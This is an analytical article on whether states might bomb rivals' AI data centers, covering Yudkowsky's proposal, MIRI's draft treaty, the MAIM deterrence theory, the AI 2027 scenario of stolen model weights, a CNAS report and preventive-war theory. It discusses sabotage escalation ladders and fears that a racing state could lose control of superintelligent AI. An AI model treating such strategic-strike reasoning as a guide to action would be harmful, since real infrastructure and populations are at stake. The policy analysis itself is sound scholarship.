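# Military Strikes on a Rival's AI Data Centers as Retaliation or Prevention

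## What a strike on AI computing means and why states might consider one

A strike on AI computing is a military attack on the data centers where another country's companies or government train and run artificial intelligence. Most writing about such strikes concerns kinetic ones, which physically destroy their targets with missiles, bombs, drones or explosives, as opposed to cyberattacks, which work through software. Strategists usually have the United States and China in mind, and they worry mainly that one will steal the other's most advanced AI model or come close to building a system that would let it dominate the other.

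### Models, chips and buildings

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets through training. The developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and later gives it tasks and rewards success. At each step, a program adjusts the weights so that the model does slightly better. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a question or write software. Training and inference both require compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them. The chips are called accelerators, and Nvidia makes the best-known ones.

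Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability yet reached, uses many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The accelerators have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them close together. A company can spread inference over many sites because each copy of a model can work alone. Training and inference have become less distinct, since much of training now consists of having the model attempt problems, which is itself large-scale inference.

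Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, which is roughly the definition in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could speed up every later military invention. It might gain what they call "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue its rivals in most conflicts while their nuclear weapons still deterred it. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat the nuclear deterrent, for instance by locating submarines that now hide in the ocean. Other writers call a lead so large that no rival could resist the state that holds it a decisive strategic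 advantage.

CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals. The state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons and influence at a bearable cost, and it might sometimes fail. The case for bombing a data center before a rival's breakthrough is therefore only as strong as the belief that the breakthrough would be decisive.

From outside, a large AI data center looks like a cluster of warehouses beside an electrical substation. The halls hold racks of accelerators and storage for data and model weights. Fast cables and switches link the accelerators so that they work, in effect, as one machine, and fiber lines connect the site to outside networks. Power comes from the grid or an on-site plant, with batteries and generators as backup. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so cooling equipment has to run whenever the chips do. Connor Martin,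 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, puts the historical average for data centers of all kinds at about 100,000 square feet and notes that those for frontier AI can be far larger. The planners of one campus in the United Arab Emirates originally envisioned ten square miles, though that plan is reportedly under review.

### Why compute is the target

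A state could in principle try to hold back a rival's AI by targeting its researchers, methods, models or hardware, but force works poorly against most of these.

Model weights are easy to copy. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about a trillion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they take up about two terabytes, roughly what a portable drive holds. The developers of many leading Chinese models publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers also move. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and a growing share of them stay there to work. Methods spread through people and publications. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the channels,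 along with espionage.

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin argues that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips now have an importance similar to that of uranium, which allowed the states that secured it to enforce rules and limit who built bombs.

The comparison between chips and uranium is useful but fails in one respect. Control of uranium limits the number of bombs because each bomb contains some, but a trained model does not contain the chips that trained it. It usually needs far less hardware to run than to train, and that hardware can be somewhere else. Destroying a data center can therefore interrupt a training run and reduce how many copies of a model a rival can run, but it does not affect a copy of the weights in another building.

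### Three purposes

A state that finds a rival has copied the weights of its best model might retaliate by attacking the data centers where the rival would run them. It may want to punish the theft so that nobody tries again, or to take away the benefit. Striking any data center the thief values could serve as punishment, but taking away the benefit requires reaching the hardware on which the stolen model runs or could run. In either case, the attacker has to be confident about who took the weights, and it will probably have to convince other governments too.

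A state might strike to prevent a breakthrough if it believes a rival is close to superintelligence or something near it. It may fear that the rival will succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues add that it may also fear that a rival in a hurry will lose control of its own AI and endanger everyone. They expect that some leaders who face either prospect may consider sabotage or attacks on data centers. From this they develop Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

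A strike can enforce an agreement only if states have already accepted a limit, for example on the size of training runs, and have warned that they will destroy a data center that exceeds it. The target would then have known the rule and the consequence in advance, unlike the target of a preventive strike. No such agreement exists at present. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which is far short of a cap on training.

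Military strategists distinguish between preventive and pre-emptive attacks. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and is made when no attack by the rival is imminent. A pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to attack. A strike on a training run would nearly always be preventive, because a partly trained model poses no immediate threat. It would be pre-emptive only if the striking state believed that the rival was about to use its AI as a weapon, for example in a cyberattack that disables the striking state's defenses. Many governments and lawyers accept pre-emption as self-defense in at least some cases, but far fewer accept prevention.

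The other pair of terms, delay and denial, describes a strike's results. Delay means the rival gets a capability later, and denial means it never does. Bombing alone can plausibly produce delay. Denial would seem to require repeated strikes, lasting control over the supply of chips, or a political settlement, because the rival's engineers would keep their knowledge and factories could make more chips. Writers on the subject do not always say which result they claim a strike would achieve.

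### Where the United States and China stand

Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, was about eight months behind. ChinaTalk puts the gap at six to seven months by public release dates. It adds two more months as a personal estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

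The newest assessment, from late November 2026, is Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months, as Washington closes the loopholes that let Chinese companies rent chips elsewhere in Asia and as American companies defend themselves against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The nine-month gap is a projection, and the article supports it partly with an Epoch finding of a gap of six to seven months, which it cites as if it covered intelligence in general. That figure seems to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which measured only cybersecurity tasks.

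In October 2026, however, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models just 3 percent behind their American rivals on LiveBench, a prominent test made up of questions and puzzles, compared with 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). I would not read much into the 3 percent, because when both sides score above 80 on a test, a small difference in points can conceal a large one in ability. The gap also depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 44 against 78 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. A Chinese lag of six to nine months looks like a fair estimate for the end of 2026.

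The gap in hardware is far wider. ChinaTalk reports that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours applies the same figure to the two countries as a whole. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk draws on, calculates that the American labs' compute advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

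The gap between the two countries affects which might strike and why. The country with the best model has the most to lose from theft, so at present it is mainly the United States that might be tempted to retaliate. The country that is behind has more reason to fear the other's breakthrough, so it is mainly China that might be tempted to strike preventively. These positions could change, and American analysts are already considering the reverse case. CNAS recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI, and that Washington prepare to steal the technology if China gets there first. The size of the gap also affects how much a delay would matter. A strike that delayed China by two months would leave the United States ahead, while one that delayed the United States by a year might put China in the lead.

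### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, press reports contain no case of a state bombing a peer's data centers over a stolen model or an approaching AI breakthrough. Ukraine has, however, struck Russian AI computing in retaliation for other attacks. In October 2026 its drones hit three data centers of Yandex, the Russian internet company, in answer to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that these sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia accelerators that Russia cannot easily replace. That month's attacks reached sites in six Russian regions, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). Russia has also continued its strikes. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports a drone strike on a data center in Dnipro on the night of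 December 2, citing the Russian defense ministry for the claim that the site served Ukraine's armed forces. Earlier in the year, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

All of these attacks took place during wars already under way, and none hit a frontier AI developer; the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind. The attacks are good evidence that armed forces can reach such buildings and will treat them as targets, but much weaker evidence about whether a state at peace would start hostilities this way against a nuclear-armed equal.

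### Four questions

Whether such a strike makes sense depends first on whether the attacker can find the target. A building that covers many acres is easy to see, but it is harder to know which building holds a particular training run or a stolen set of weights, and some of the chips that Chinese companies have used are in other Asian countries. Whether the attacker can hit the target depends on distance, air defenses and how far the owner has hardened the site, for example by burying it, reinforcing it or duplicating its supplies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, observes that operators have so far protected their sites mostly against intruders and equipment failure, with little thought for attack from the air.

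The third question is how much the attacker would gain, which depends on how many months the rival would lose and whether it could make up the loss with chips elsewhere or a surviving copy of the model. The last question is what the rival would do next. It might give way, rebuild secretly underground, bomb the attacker's own data centers, or go to war. Success on the first three counts does not determine the rival's response and could make it worse, since a state that has lost something it thought vital has more reason to hit back.

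## Proposals and written scenarios for striking data centers

Public discussion of bombing data centers goes back at least to March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little, and set out his own proposal in TIME. Other writers have since considered strikes for different reasons, such as deterring a rival from a bid for dominance or keeping China from reaching AGI first.

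### Enforcing a worldwide ban

Yudkowsky expects that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI much smarter than people, everyone on Earth will die. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would shut down their large clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as methods improved. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, members should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

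A country could become a target by building a cluster, even before it had trained anything there. The purpose of the strike also differs from national strategists' usual aims. The attacking countries would already have given up large training runs themselves, so they could not use the strike to get ahead.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* wrongly reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten nuclear attack on countries that would not stop their research. In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant a conventional strike, which the allies would carry out even if the data center's owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. Vice's headline was closer to what he wrote, because he did want governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear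 exchange.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce in advance that they were willing to strike data centers. Suppose that Britain, the United States and China have come to believe that a large training run could kill everyone, and that Russia is building a cluster anyway. Russia threatens nuclear retaliation and expects the three countries to back down, but they intend to strike. A clear warning might prevent the war that follows. Yudkowsky pointed out that the warning would be just as necessary if the three countries were mistaken about the danger, because Russia would still need to predict what they will do.

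Critics objected that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said it was extraordinary for an alliance to declare that it would strike nonmembers. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the attack gives little guidance on the case he found hardest, in which the target can retaliate with nuclear weapons. He did not expect any government to adopt his plan.

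### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, put a similar idea into treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

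Article XII of the draft would let members take what Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions. A member would need credible evidence that a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The permitted measures range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

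The draft also bars a member that uses force from annexing territory or pursuing regime change. The member must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended or once the owner surrenders or destroys the chips. The protection for civilians is looser, since members would minimize harm to them "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate for it, but a country outside the coalition would not have made that promise.

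A member could strike without the coalition's permission, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. At first, the council would consist only of the United States and China. It would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. If one suspected the other of cheating, it might well have to use its own intelligence to decide whether to attack.

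*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, differs on this point. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a majority can order an inspection over the suspect's objection. Outsiders would find intent hard to prove, so under the draft's definitions members would presume that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the training limits is aiming at superintelligence. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and members could still strike it afterwards. The drafters had in mind the failures of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including North Korea, which left that treaty and built nuclear weapons.

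Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense, and they call such action pre-emptive. By the usual definitions, most of it would be preventive, since a country that breaks the training limit may have no plan to attack anyone. They reply that the country's plans hardly matter. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that superhuman AI built with present methods will most likely end in catastrophe, whoever builds it. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. A government that puts the risk far lower has little reason to accept the bombing of its data center as self-defense.

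They defend including military action in the text on much the same grounds as Yudkowsky. Arms control agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken, but a government that sees superintelligence as a prize rather than a danger may need the threat made explicit. MIRI staff argue elsewhere that the agreement could work even if some countries did not join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the plants that make them and cloud computing could detect and deter the holdouts.

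Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because their draft lets countries keep their chips for permitted uses, a government that decided to break the agreement might get far before anyone could stop it. They estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if the members instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the milder version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept, and they concede that neither the United States nor China is ready to accept even that.

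### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses a world without such a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The three think MAIM, their theory of deterrence by sabotage, already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

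Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the means of sabotage as an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage to learn how far its rival has come. It can then try covert sabotage, followed by cyberattacks that the rival is bound to notice, and then kinetic attacks on data centers. The next step is wider conflict, in which the state threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues neither recommend bombing nor expect it to be needed, because they think the earlier steps will usually be enough.

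Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence theory proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy", depends on the claim that a destabilizing AI project is relatively easy to sabotage. The paper applies this claim to the whole range of methods, from hidden cyberattacks to missiles, but what is true of one method is not automatically true of another. If a state isolates its computers so well that hackers cannot get in, its rival can no longer use the quiet methods that made sabotage look easy, and has to choose between bombing and letting the project continue. Bombing may be technically simple but still very hard for a leader to order. Critics add that MAIM could itself set off escalation and that a rival's progress may be too hard to observe.

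Hendrycks and colleagues make one practical recommendation about kinetic attacks, which is to build large data centers far from cities. They take the idea from the nuclear era, when the superpowers put missile silos and command posts away from large populations. If a rival struck, fewer people would die, and the victim's government might feel less pressure to escalate. But lower casualties would also make it easier for the attacker to go ahead. Within a theory of deterrence this is partly an advantage, since a threat works better when the other side believes it, though companies choosing sites for data centers may not see it as one.

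The threat in MAIM is much vaguer than the one in MIRI's draft, in which Scher and colleagues set a numerical limit that no training run may exceed. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to aggressive bids for dominance and leave states to work out between them which projects count. They do urge governments to clarify the escalation ladder in advance and to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary uses of AI. Until governments do so, a country could unknowingly pass the point at which its rival would strike.

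### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. It includes the theft of a leading model. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI.

At the start of 2027 in the story, the Chinese government has brought its leading AI researchers together under state direction and is gathering chips in a heavily guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant. OpenBrain is still ahead. Its newest model, the unreleased Agent-2, speeds up the company's own research. In February, Chinese spies copy Agent-2's weights. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer, the company tells the White House, and officials recognize the theft as a state operation.

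The government sends military and intelligence personnel to strengthen OpenBrain's security, and the president authorizes retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. By then about 40 percent of China's AI computing is in the guarded zone, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious, while DeepCent's engineers hurry to get the stolen model running to speed up their own research.

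The theft does not lead to any bombing. American officials consider kinetic strikes about six months later, in August 2027, for a different reason. AI systems now dominate the research at OpenBrain, and the officials have begun to fear that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Their options include attacking Chinese data centers and seizing the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors to give to OpenBrain. China's leaders have a much smaller share of the world's computing power and see the gap widening. They consider action against Taiwan, whose plants make most of the chips in American AI data centers. The story then splits into two endings, and neither country bombs the other's data centers in either one.

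In "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president retaliates for the theft of an AI model with a cyberattack rather than an airstrike, even though the culprit is known and American intelligence could identify where the stolen model was about to be used. Officials consider bombing only when they are thinking about who will win the AI race, which makes it prevention rather than retaliation. I know of no evidence that real leaders would make the same distinction, but the scenario suggests that theft alone may seem too small a reason to start a war.

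The Chinese zone also shows how defending against one kind of attack can increase exposure to another. Gathering the chips in one isolated place protects them from spies and hackers, but an attacker with missiles would need to hit fewer places. China's option is different because the loss of Taiwan's chip plants would cut off the supply of new chips but leave existing U.S. data centers standing. It would act more slowly than a strike on data centers and would probably hurt China and much of the world too.

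### The CNAS report and its headlines

The most prominent recent text is *Superpowers and AGI*, which Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, published through CNAS on August 27, 2026. Stokes assumes, without predicting a date, that AGI is imminent or already here, and asks how the United States and China would then compete. He calls this method informed speculation.

Stokes divides the competition into four phases. At first both states are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then only one has it, and finally both do. A strike meant to stop a rival would come mainly in the second phase. Stokes warns, however, that the phases may blur if AGI does not arrive all at once or if outsiders cannot see it arrive. In that case Washington might never have a clear moment to decide.

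Only one of Stokes's nine recommendations, the scenario exercise on when and how to intervene, deals directly with stopping China. Others would help officials make that decision or avoid having to make it. He wants a better way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and diplomatic channels with China that include AGI on the agenda.

According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes's report also says that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI systems by sending people in or by cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He ranks kinetic attack as the most dangerous option. Wilkins takes this state to be the United States, but the wording is general and describes China's options equally well. China may be the more realistic reading, since American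 companies are currently ahead.

Stokes went further at an online event about the report. The South China Morning Post, as quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, reported that he urged American agencies to prepare for scenarios requiring extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers. He said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Officials would also have to work out which facilities to attack, which weapons to use, and how great the risk of a general war would be. He added that bombing would cross a threshold never before crossed in U.S.-China relations. He compared this work to how an earlier generation of policymakers learned to think about nuclear weapons.

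The headlines grew stronger as the story spread. The South China Morning Post's headline described the United States as "urged to consider" strikes, a fair summary of what Stokes said at the event. Wilkins's headline for Futurism included "It's Time To Consider Military Strikes", and his article described the idea as bombing the data centers "to smithereens". He also presents several of Stokes's remarks about bombing as passages from the report, although they seem to come from the event. The OECD's database of AI incidents then added an entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). According to the entry's summary, which was written by software, the report itself suggested strikes and critics widely called the recommendation reckless. The OECD notes that such entries do not represent its official views.

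The report recommends an exercise, which could also persuade officials never to strike, so it is wrong to say that the report "proposes" strikes. But an exercise on when and how to intervene assumes that intervention could sometimes be right, and the preparations Stokes described at the event would leave the government with a list of targets and a choice of weapons. A Chinese official who read an accurate account of his remarks would still have reason to worry.

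### How much the authors' agreement is worth

None of these writers speaks for a government. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI want to stop the AI race altogether. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the rivals to restrain one another, and Stokes wants the United States to compete successfully while controlling the risk of war. People with such different aims all discuss attacks on data centers, which is good evidence that officials would hear the suggestion in a crisis, probably from more than one side.

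The writers' agreement is much weaker evidence that a strike would achieve anything, because their arguments all rest on the same premise, that a breakthrough requires a great deal of computing in places an attacker can identify. Scher and colleagues explain how this premise could fail. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and a much smaller and less conspicuous cluster could handle it. They would therefore restrict research as well as chips, and bombing cannot restrict research.

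A written scenario cannot test its own assumptions. *AI 2027* assumes that China will have isolated its chips by the time of the American cyberattack, so the attack fails. If the scenario had assumed weaker Chinese security, the attack could have succeeded, and the pressure to consider bombing might never have arisen.

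## Theories of preventive war applied to advanced AI

Most people who discuss striking data centers imagine a government that fears it will be weaker later. Political scientists have studied that fear for decades, mainly in cases of rising powers and nuclear programs, and some have recently applied their theories to AI. The theories identify what a leader would have to believe before choosing to attack, but they cannot provide a reliable probability of an attack.

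### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should prefer a settlement that roughly matches it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to bluff. The other part is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer some bargain to war, but neither can trust the other to keep it, because no higher authority will enforce it.

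Preventive war comes from the commitment problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 40 to each state, so both would do better with an even split, worth 50. But if one state will have a 90 percent chance of winning a year from now, war will then be worth nothing to the weaker state (a 10 percent chance of 100, minus 10), and the stronger one could demand everything. The rising state may sincerely offer to split evenly forever, since that is better for it than fighting today. But nothing will hold it to that offer next year, so the declining state may prefer 40 now to nothing later.

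Fearon argues that a state's growing power leads to preventive war only when the state cannot credibly promise not to use that power to demand more later (the commitment problem). If it could, both states would accept a settlement and avoid the losses of fighting. A small or slow shift in power is also less dangerous, because the rising state can concede enough now to make up for what its rival will lose later. Superintelligence might produce a shift that is both huge and fast. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

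AI may also make bluffing and misjudgment worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

### Hidden programs

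*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and sudden shifts in power result from a government's decision to invest in weapons. If rivals can see the investment, they can usually deter it by threatening to attack. If the government can hide it, it may hope to finish the weapon before anyone can stop it. Its rivals know this and may attack on suspicion alone. In the paper's model, the more effective such attacks are, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that has no weapons program. The paper's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

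Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add time to the theory. A nuclear program takes years, and a rival can observe the program's progress only imperfectly. The rival can wait while it thinks the bomb is far off, and has the strongest reason to attack once it thinks success is near. It may overestimate or underestimate that progress.

These models fit AI only in part. A country can do without a bomb, so a threat to attack any bomb program is at least coherent. But companies build AI data centers to sell services, and no large economy would readily give them up, so a rival could infer little about a government's intentions from investment alone. The rival would have to judge how close a project is to a dangerous capability, which is the kind of estimate that states get wrong in Bas and Coe's model.

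### What RAND's analysts concluded

The most direct application of these ideas to AI comes from RAND, an American research organization. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identify four variables that affect whether a state would attack to stop a rival's AGI program or limit its effects:

- **The expected shift in power.** The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last.
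- **The effectiveness of preventive action.** An attack is more tempting if it would really hold the rival back.
- **The cost of preventive action**, including escalation.
- **The perceived inevitability of conflict.** Leaders may expect the rival to attack them once it is stronger, or to make intolerable demands.

They apply the variables to three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. An attack would make sense only to a leader who believed that AGI would shift power irreversibly, that the shift would leave the country at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying it, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. The last belief is especially hard to hold about a nuclear-armed rival.

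"Low" here is a judgment, since nobody has observed an AGI race from beginning to end. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war improbable but compares the likelihood of preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. A state might bomb a data center and the victim might decide not to escalate, so a low probability of war does not establish an equally low probability of a strike.

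In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the study that leaders who understand how powerful AI might become are also the most likely to attack over it. People who warn governments about superintelligence could therefore make war more likely, though Clark does not think this is enough reason to keep leaders uninformed. The risk is smaller if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because states that are behind will expect to have time to catch up.

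### A worked example

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows how the four variables interact. Suppose a leader thinks a rival's AI project carries a 30 percent chance of a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 30. A strike would cut that chance to 20 percent, reducing the expected loss by 10, but it would also create a 15 percent chance of a war with a loss of 100, adding an expected loss of 15. The strike would not be worthwhile because it adds more expected loss than it removes. If it cut the chance of the original loss to 5 percent instead, it would remove 25 and still add 15, so it would be worthwhile.

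In general, a strike is worthwhile if (*p* − *s*) × *L* is greater than *w* × *C*, where *p* is the chance of the loss without a strike, *s* is the chance with one, *L* is the size of the loss, *w* is the risk of war that the strike adds, and *C* is the harm that war would cause. The table varies one or two of these values at a time.

| Case | Chance of loss without and with a strike | Gain | Expected cost of added war risk | Net |
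|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak strike | 30%, 20% | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Strong strike | 30%, 5% | 25 | 15 | +10 |
| Strong strike, war costs 500 | 30%, 5% | 25 | 75 | −50 |
| Weak strike, more alarmed leader | 90%, 60% | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weak strike, 10% chance of the same war anyway | 30%, 20% | 10 | 5 | +5 |

The third case most closely resembles a confrontation between nuclear powers. If war would be five times as bad as the loss the leader fears, even a perfect strike, which would gain 30, is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 6 percent risk of war. In the fourth case, the same weak strike becomes attractive because the leader is more certain of disaster. As the last case shows, belief in inevitable conflict is dangerous because a leader who expects war anyway counts only the risk that the strike adds.

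A strike with a positive net value can still be a worse choice than an agreement. The strong strike has a net value of 10, but an agreement that cut the chance of the loss from 30 to 15 percent without adding any risk of war would have a net value of 15. The example also assumes that the strike has a lasting effect. If the rival could rebuild in a few months, the chance of the loss might soon return to 30 percent or higher, since the rival would have more reason to hurry.

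### Preserving a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash's other main finding is that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is surprising if one considers only motive, because a state that fails to prevent a rival's monopoly may fall under the rival's control, while a state that loses its own may fall back to rough equality. The difference in motive is even greater if early leads last, since a leader whose rival reaches AGI a year later would still be ahead, but a state that is behind may never catch up.

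The finding is easier to defend on grounds of ability and knowledge. A state that already had AGI might use it to improve its cyberattacks, locate its rival's projects and protect itself against retaliation. Its attack could achieve more, with less harm to itself. It would also have seen what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to stop the first AGI would have to risk war based on a forecast. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

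But early AGI might not make its owner much safer. A system that matched human experts could design better defenses, but people would still have to build and test them while the rival's missiles remained ready. Unlike a state falling behind, a monopolist could also use its lead to strengthen its defenses, or offer its rival some of the benefits in exchange for limits on the rival's program. The finding is therefore plausible if AGI quickly reduces the danger of retaliation, but much less so otherwise.

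If the finding holds, the United States, as the country in the lead, might also be tempted to strike preventively. If AGI arrived while China was still six to nine months behind, American leaders would have about that long to decide whether to strike, unless AGI itself widened the gap.

### Nuclear weapons and beliefs about AI

The case for a preventive strike depends heavily on whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays, addresses this question. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the essays. One contributor is James Fearon, who wrote the 1995 article on the causes of war.

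Fearon argues that AGI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test them together, and the rival could add decoys or move its weapons. A missile defense would have to stop every method of delivery, including any the rival adopted in response. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it unsafe for the United States or South Korea to invade, even though its economy is tiny compared with theirs. A country that AGI had made enormously rich would face the same difficulty with any well-prepared nuclear power.

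He concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a pre-emptive attack. If he is right, nuclear weapons weaken the argument for a strike. They reduce the feared loss, because the state that is behind can still protect its vital interests, and they make attacking the leader more dangerous. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of escalation. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A government whose data centers had been bombed on its own soil might well care more than the attacker.

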